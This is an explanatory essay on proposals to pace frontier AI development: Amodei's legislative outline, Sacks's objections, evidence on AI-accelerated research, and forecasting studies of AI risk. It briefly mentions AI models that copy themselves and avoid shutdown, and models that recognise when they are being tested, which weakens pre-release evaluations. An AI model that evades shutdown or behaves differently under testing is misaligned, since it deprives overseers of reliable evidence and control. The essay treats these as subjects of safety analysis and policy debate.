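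Only Altman's reply contained a specific promise, and OpenAI has begun to keep it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic had let in six METR staff a month earlier. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

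Admitting evaluators was the easiest of Amodei's three steps, because a company can do it without waiting for its competitors. It is meant to let outsiders check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but it doesn't slow development by itself.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

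1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly the access of an employee.
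4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model might have to wait before it can help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes well beyond the power over releases that Amodei asked for in June, and would cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. He also wants published procedures for any decision to block a model, to prevent officials from acting arbitrarily or in secret, as critics say they did with Fable 5.

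The last two principles are the least developed. A regulator would need a way to measure how capable a model is and how fast the whole industry is moving. Computing power, which California and the EU use as a threshold, is a poor measure of either, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones.

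Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. If a company trains a leading model every four months and uses each one to help build the next, a two-week wait would lengthen that cycle by a little over a tenth. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress, the company would have to wait about four months each cycle to return to the old pace. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, which seems fair.

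### What the evidence on speed measures

The best outside evidence for Amodei's first concern is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November after seeing internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

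Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible if the evidence describes research methods, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's choice of what to withhold.

Anthropic itself makes a more limited claim. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which a company can cross through either an observed or an expected speed-up. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

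In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of staff-assigned research tasks that its agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures don't translate directly into faster research. If staff time were the only constraint, and agents did 46% of the work without taking up any of that time, the same staff could finish about 1.85 times as much. At 23%, they could finish 1.3 times as much. The true gain is probably smaller, since people must check the agents' work and experiments also need computing power. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they expect an agent to manage.

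METR's estimate covers clearly defined tasks at one company, and OpenAI's covers success at work that people assigned, so neither measures danger. They also don't show whether faster progress makes models more likely to break rules, or how much safety research has sped up. The speed of safety research matters a great deal to Amodei's argument. If AI also doubled the speed of alignment research, safety work might keep pace with capabilities, though each year would still bring larger changes for everyone else to absorb. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, writes that most recent outside reports can't rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research within one or two years. That is a reason to prepare for an acceleration, but it is a weaker finding than a forecast that one will happen.

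### Whether anyone can still react in time

If METR's estimate holds for the whole industry, AI progress is twice as fast as before, and a law that takes just as long to arrive would find products that had changed about twice as much. California's law on companion chatbots took effect 22 months after Sewell Setzer's death, which at the new speed would bring as much progress as 44 months did before. The eight months that the EU took to pass its omnibus would bring as much as 16 did. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up. In his June essay, Amodei compared legislatures to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

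But legislatures are the slowest part of the response. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving an order, and Character.AI announced new safety measures the day Setzer's mother sued. Companies can often react in time if they know about a problem, but OpenAI's staff did not fully understand theirs for almost eight weeks.

Faster progress is therefore a strong reason to set up incident reporting, evaluators and a power to withdraw models now, since a legislature couldn't create them quickly in an emergency. It is a reason to limit the pace of development only if these measures would still be too slow, as they might be for harms like the botnet, which could spread before anyone withdrew the model.

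### Sacks's reply

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves the frontier developers, so if their leaders think superintelligence is too dangerous to build, the easiest solution is for them not to build it, which requires no law. Constantin reports that he rejects the requests attached to the promise. He told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, liability and pressure from customers already discipline them. He also questioned METR's independence.

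His first point has some support, because Anthropic did delay its next model without any law. But voluntary delay is weaker as a general solution. Suppose there are four leading companies. A company that slows down alone loses 10 in sales, but if all four slow down, each loses only 2. Each company's slowdown also lowers a shared risk, and that reduction is worth 3 to every company. A company that slows down alone therefore gains 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off, whereas if all four slow down, each gains 12 and loses 2, leaving it 10 better off.

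Even then, a company that keeps going while the other three slow down gets 9 from the lower risk, and may take some of their customers. It does better by breaking the agreement if those customers are worth more than 1 to it. That is why Amodei wants every company to be under the same obligation. But the example assumes that the companies believe in the risk. If Sacks is right that the fear is a panic, the shared benefit is close to zero, and nobody gains from slowing down.

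The warning about a cartel is also reasonable. If competitors agree to delay their products, customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the old ones, whatever the companies' motives. Sacks's own advice is in some tension with this warning, since two rivals who "agree" not to build something may be violating antitrust law unless each decides separately. A public law that limits everyone's pace would mostly avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule set by officials who answer to voters. Amodei's November essay relies more on such a law than his September one did, so the objection applies less to it.

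Other Republicans emphasised China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create, but without the United States falling behind. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, since pacing would not halt development. Johnson's first argument would still apply, in a weaker form, to any slowdown that used up the American lead.

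### Liability together with regulation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks Sacks has set up a false choice between liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that airlines face both lawsuits and detailed safety rules. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says that cars, drugs and financial services are also subject to both liability and a system of standards, checks and incident investigations.

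Marcus had the same argument with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let injured people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how many existing laws applied to AI. Hawley found it hard to believe that courts would be slower than Congress, and said the threat of a suit was powerful in itself. The chatbot cases have since supported both men. Companies changed their products soon after families sued, but the courts have still not settled whether a chatbot's words are a product. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley favoured both liability and regulation.

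Marcus is right that approval and liability can coexist, and Shavell's models show why a country may want both. But Sacks's worry that approval could displace liability has a basis in American law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocks many state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. Whether approval blocks lawsuits depends largely on how Congress writes the statute.

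In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. He describes liability as a duty to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, which is narrower than the EU's strict liability. Still, he and Sacks now seem to agree that approval should not replace lawsuits.

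### Who gains from the rules

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes the charge of self-interest most fully. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears. When Amodei wrote the September essay, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out.

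Vice President JD Vance had made a more general version of the argument in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

Evidence for the charge would include rules that burden competitors much more than Anthropic, a change of position that followed the company's fortunes, and private lobbying to weaken what Amodei supports in public. Evidence that the company made real sacrifices, or asked for rules that would bind it more than its competitors, would weaken the charge.

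The evidence for the charge is mixed so far. Anthropic's proposals on China fit it best. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back companies such as Z.ai, whose open models do much of what Anthropic's do for less than half the price. These measures could also be good policy, but Anthropic gives up little by supporting them. The charge does not fit well with Anthropic's support for liability, stricter state laws and a government power to stop its own training, or with its August 2024 letter, in which it anticipated stricter rules at a time when it was not yet ahead.

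A speed limit on AI development could either hurt or help the leading company. It would restrict the leader first, because only a leader can advance the frontier, and competitors could use the time to catch up. But if the law slowed everyone equally, it would protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect. The outcome depends on details Amodei has not yet specified, such as whether a company in second place would also have to wait.

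Karpf's doubts about the evaluators are stronger. He points out that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will either be outmatched or end up applying for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Amodei's answer is to make access compulsory, which he had already asked governments to do in September. That would stop a company from throwing its evaluators out, but it would not settle who pays them.

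In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that, so the review is early evidence that METR is independent. It also counts against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates the power of its models to impress investors, at least in that report. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see in the November assessment, and Karpf worries about this kind of control.

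Opponents of regulation have interests too. Marcus suggests that investors like Sacks may want to protect their stakes in AI companies. The same test applies to them, and it gives different results for people with similar views. Midha opposed both SB 1047 and liability for model developers, a position that would have spared Andreessen Horowitz's companies the costs of both. Sacks accepts liability, so his position is less convenient for developers. It would be more convincing if he backed laws that made lawsuits easier to win, such as the EU rule that lets courts order developers to disclose evidence.

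People's motives affect how carefully we should check their claims, but not whether the claims are true. Amodei could profit from limits on the pace of AI development and still be right about the botnet, and Sacks could profit from light regulation and still be right that the fear is a panic.

### What Congress and Trump might do

The proposals differ most in how early anyone outside the company could step in.

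| Stage | Amodei's November outline | California's SB 53 | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Company assesses the risk; government can block training | No separate check | Company decides |
| Company uses the model internally | Embedded evaluators; a wait before the model helps build others | Regular risk summaries for the state | Company decides |
| Release | Compulsory outside tests; government can block release | Published risk summary | Company decides |
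| After an incident or harm | Disclosure of serious incidents; liability | Incident reports; fines | Product liability; lost customers |

Stanton writes that federal legislation has largely stalled. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, under its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei had opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules in exchange.

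Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed before the handover will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised a series of social media posts he wrote in mid-September about winning the AI race, and at the end of November Stanton still described him as dismissing calls for regulation. But his administration has become slightly more open to outside evaluation. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators. Trump therefore seems willing to encourage outside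 checks, but it isn't clear that he would sign a law requiring them.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects a veto, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, and thinks Republicans may cooperate now that they have seen how inaction hurt them. If the new Congress started in January and took eight months, as the EU did with its omnibus, it would finish in September 2027, at the end of the period in which Amodei fears agents could take over the internet.

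## Why people who see the same evidence still disagree

Amodei and Sacks have watched the same models improve and read about the same incidents, yet Amodei wants to limit the pace of AI, while Sacks regards the alarm about it as a panic. Forecasting researchers have tested whether more time and discussion would reduce this kind of disagreement. In the best-known attempt, two months of argument did little to narrow it.

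### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

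Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The figures below are each group's median.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
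| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants did not credit the debate for their change of mind. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The study can't show how common either view is, because the institute chose participants who disagreed.

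Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how quickly it would transform the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger, much as Sacks and Amodei do.

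Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would mean 9.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed 8 billion people. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

### Questions that might have changed their minds

The institute asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would give the sceptics a demonstration of the danger, while its absence after years of progress would reassure the concerned group. Yet the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of sceptical and concerned participants.

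Most of the other good questions mattered to only one group. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research was going, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI led to new lethal technologies or tried to gain power. Near-term economic growth and many AI capability milestones would have changed neither group's views much.

Small expected changes are partly a matter of arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance of an alarming finding, which would raise the estimate to 0.6%. If *x* is the estimate after a reassuring finding, then:

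0.12% = (10% × 0.6%) + (90% × *x*)

This makes *x* about 0.07%. The alarming finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by five, but the sceptic doesn't expect to see it. Someone who did expect it would already have a higher estimate.

People may also give different numbers because they are answering different questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that AI risk mostly involves this kind of ignorance, so a single probability is not always the best way to express it. The trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory also left a range of possibilities, so sceptics and cautious developers can both cite it.

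### What forecasters expected in 2026

The 2023 numbers are out of date, since participants gave them only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the public put it at 35%.

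Most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, but superforecasters now think an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years is slightly more likely than the experts do. The experts' estimates for such an event depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Median expert's chance of a global catastrophe from AI | Slow progress until 2030 | Rapid progress until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
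| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the scenario where AI progresses slowly, it is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would warn governments to act before a larger one happened. People who expect such a warning see a harm that kills 50 people as terrible, but also as part of how society corrects itself.

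A fivefold difference is large, but far too small to explain the gap between the groups in 2023. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by five gives 0.6%, still well below 20%. (The comparison is loose, because the two surveys defined catastrophe differently.)

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on the overall importance of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

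The same panel expects large benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. People who agree about the risk can therefore still disagree about delaying AI development, depending on how much of this benefit they think a delay would sacrifice.

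### Forecasts that were too slow

A group's forecasting record is one reason to trust it over another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but it took less than two years.

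Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were fairly accurate. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. This error is worrying because much of the dispute in 2026 was about hacking.

Some of the most alarmed forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario explicitly described fast progress, and Todd still ranks it among the most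 accurate forecasts.

Todd's results are a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI's abilities, but they don't settle who is right about harm. In the 2023 study, the sceptics already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and they put the overall risk at 0.12%. If all the risk comes from such AI, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise their estimate only to about 0.13%. The equivalent figure for the concerned group is about 23%, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists.

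An earlier arrival could matter more, since it leaves less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Todd's results support the concerned group on this point. But he also notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Economists similarly separate AI's capabilities from its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts forecast annual economic growth of about 4% if AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Without that assumption, the median forecast was 2.5%. The faster rate would make a country much richer over time, but such growth has happened before.

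### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to alarm about AI is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

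Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

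Slow adoption leaves time to react because it limits how many people a fault can reach before somebody notices. Suppose 2% of hospitals adopt a faulty tool each year and doctors need two years to discover the fault. By then, 4% of hospitals are using it, and the rest can avoid it. If half of all hospitals had adopted it at once, their patients would have been exposed to the fault for two years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. When they had leading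 AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

This is consistent with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, because METR measured well-specified tasks. But it makes it harder to infer from that estimate that AI will soon do all of a researcher's job. METR (2025) had worked with the forecasting institute on a small survey because experts disagreed so much about what such measurements imply. On the other side, AI in mathematics went from solving hard problems with known answers to having new insights much sooner than Todd had expected. However, mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so that success is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

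Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who want to protect every existing institution from AI, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can be valuable, but only if people use the extra time to improve how institutions work.

### Resilience, and laws that are hard to undo

Both essays recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage and recover from it. For example, a hospital that keeps backups can prepare for an attack without knowing which model the attacker will use.

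Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a model has no safeguards. An email service can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a software company can use AI to find flaws in its code before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and competition among many developers. Cautious developers want many of the same measures, including the reporting duties in SB 53.

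They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it and bans on publishing weights. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If the limits did work, a few companies would control the technology, and a fault in one company's model could affect everyone who depends on it.

The effects of a licensing law can be difficult to reverse even if the law is easy to repeal. Suppose a government requires licences for five years and then decides that they were unnecessary. Repealing the law wouldn't bring back the start-ups that closed or create the ones that never opened. The licensed companies would also have money and a reason to oppose repeal. The Collingridge dilemma applies to regulation as well as to technology, because a rule is easiest to change before anyone knows how it will work.

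This objection is stronger for some policies than for others. A duty to report incidents would have almost no lasting effect if a legislature repealed it, but a licensing system could reshape the whole industry. A temporary limit on publishing a model's weights falls in between. Users lose the model's benefits during the delay, but the developer can still publish the weights later, whereas publishing them can't be undone. Option value can therefore favour a short delay for a dangerous model while counting against a permanent licensing system.

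### Where slow adoption does not help

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that need many users. A hospital's caution about AI does not stop an attacker who needs only one copy of a model, or someone trying to start an epidemic. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that no customer had used. This limit is the best objection to *AI as Normal Technology*, and it applies to the same few dangers that cautious developers most want to test for.

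AI adoption can be too fast for a legislature in one part of life and slow in another. Some products have spread quickly, as ChatGPT did before any law on companion chatbots took effect. Work has changed more slowly. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was above the typical forecast of 4% but still a small share.

AI companies are probably the least cautious adopters of their own technology. They have the expertise and the computers, they don't need permission from a hospital or a bank, and they gain directly if AI speeds up their research. If AI research adopts AI faster than the rest of the economy, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent much more capable models from appearing, though it would still limit what those models could do in most workplaces.

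Another reply, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its appeal, but the essay could still be correct.

Building resilience also takes time, and the few months' warning that hosted models give is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. A government that relies on resilience against biological attacks has to fund it well before the danger is certain, so it must act on incomplete evidence, much like a government that restricts models.

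### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than good evidence about its risks accumulates, so governments must risk either making useless rules or acting too late. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with experts nominated by some 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

The first full edition, in January 2025, pointed to two ways of easing the dilemma. Governments or companies can agree in advance that certain evidence will trigger certain precautions. This delays the expense of most precautions until a warning appears, but it works only if the warning comes before the harm. They can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release, which means that developers bear the expense from the start and somebody must decide how much evidence is enough.

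The February 2026 edition makes both approaches look harder. It warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become better at telling when they are being tested. A trigger that depends on these tests could fail to go off, and a developer could in good faith submit misleading evidence of safety. The report does not recommend particular laws. It describes using several safeguards at once, since any one may fail, and strengthening society's ability to absorb harm, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

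The dilemma depends less on the size of the risk than it first appears. If a rule cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by a tenth, it would save about 960,000 expected lives over the century, even using the sceptics' own estimate of 0.12% and again assuming 8 billion deaths. That would justify a considerable cost. The sceptics' better objection is that nobody can tell whether a rule has had that effect. No experiment can detect a fall from 0.12% to 0.108% in the chance of something that has never happened, so legislators have to judge the rule by what they can observe, such as whether tests find real faults and whether companies then fix them.
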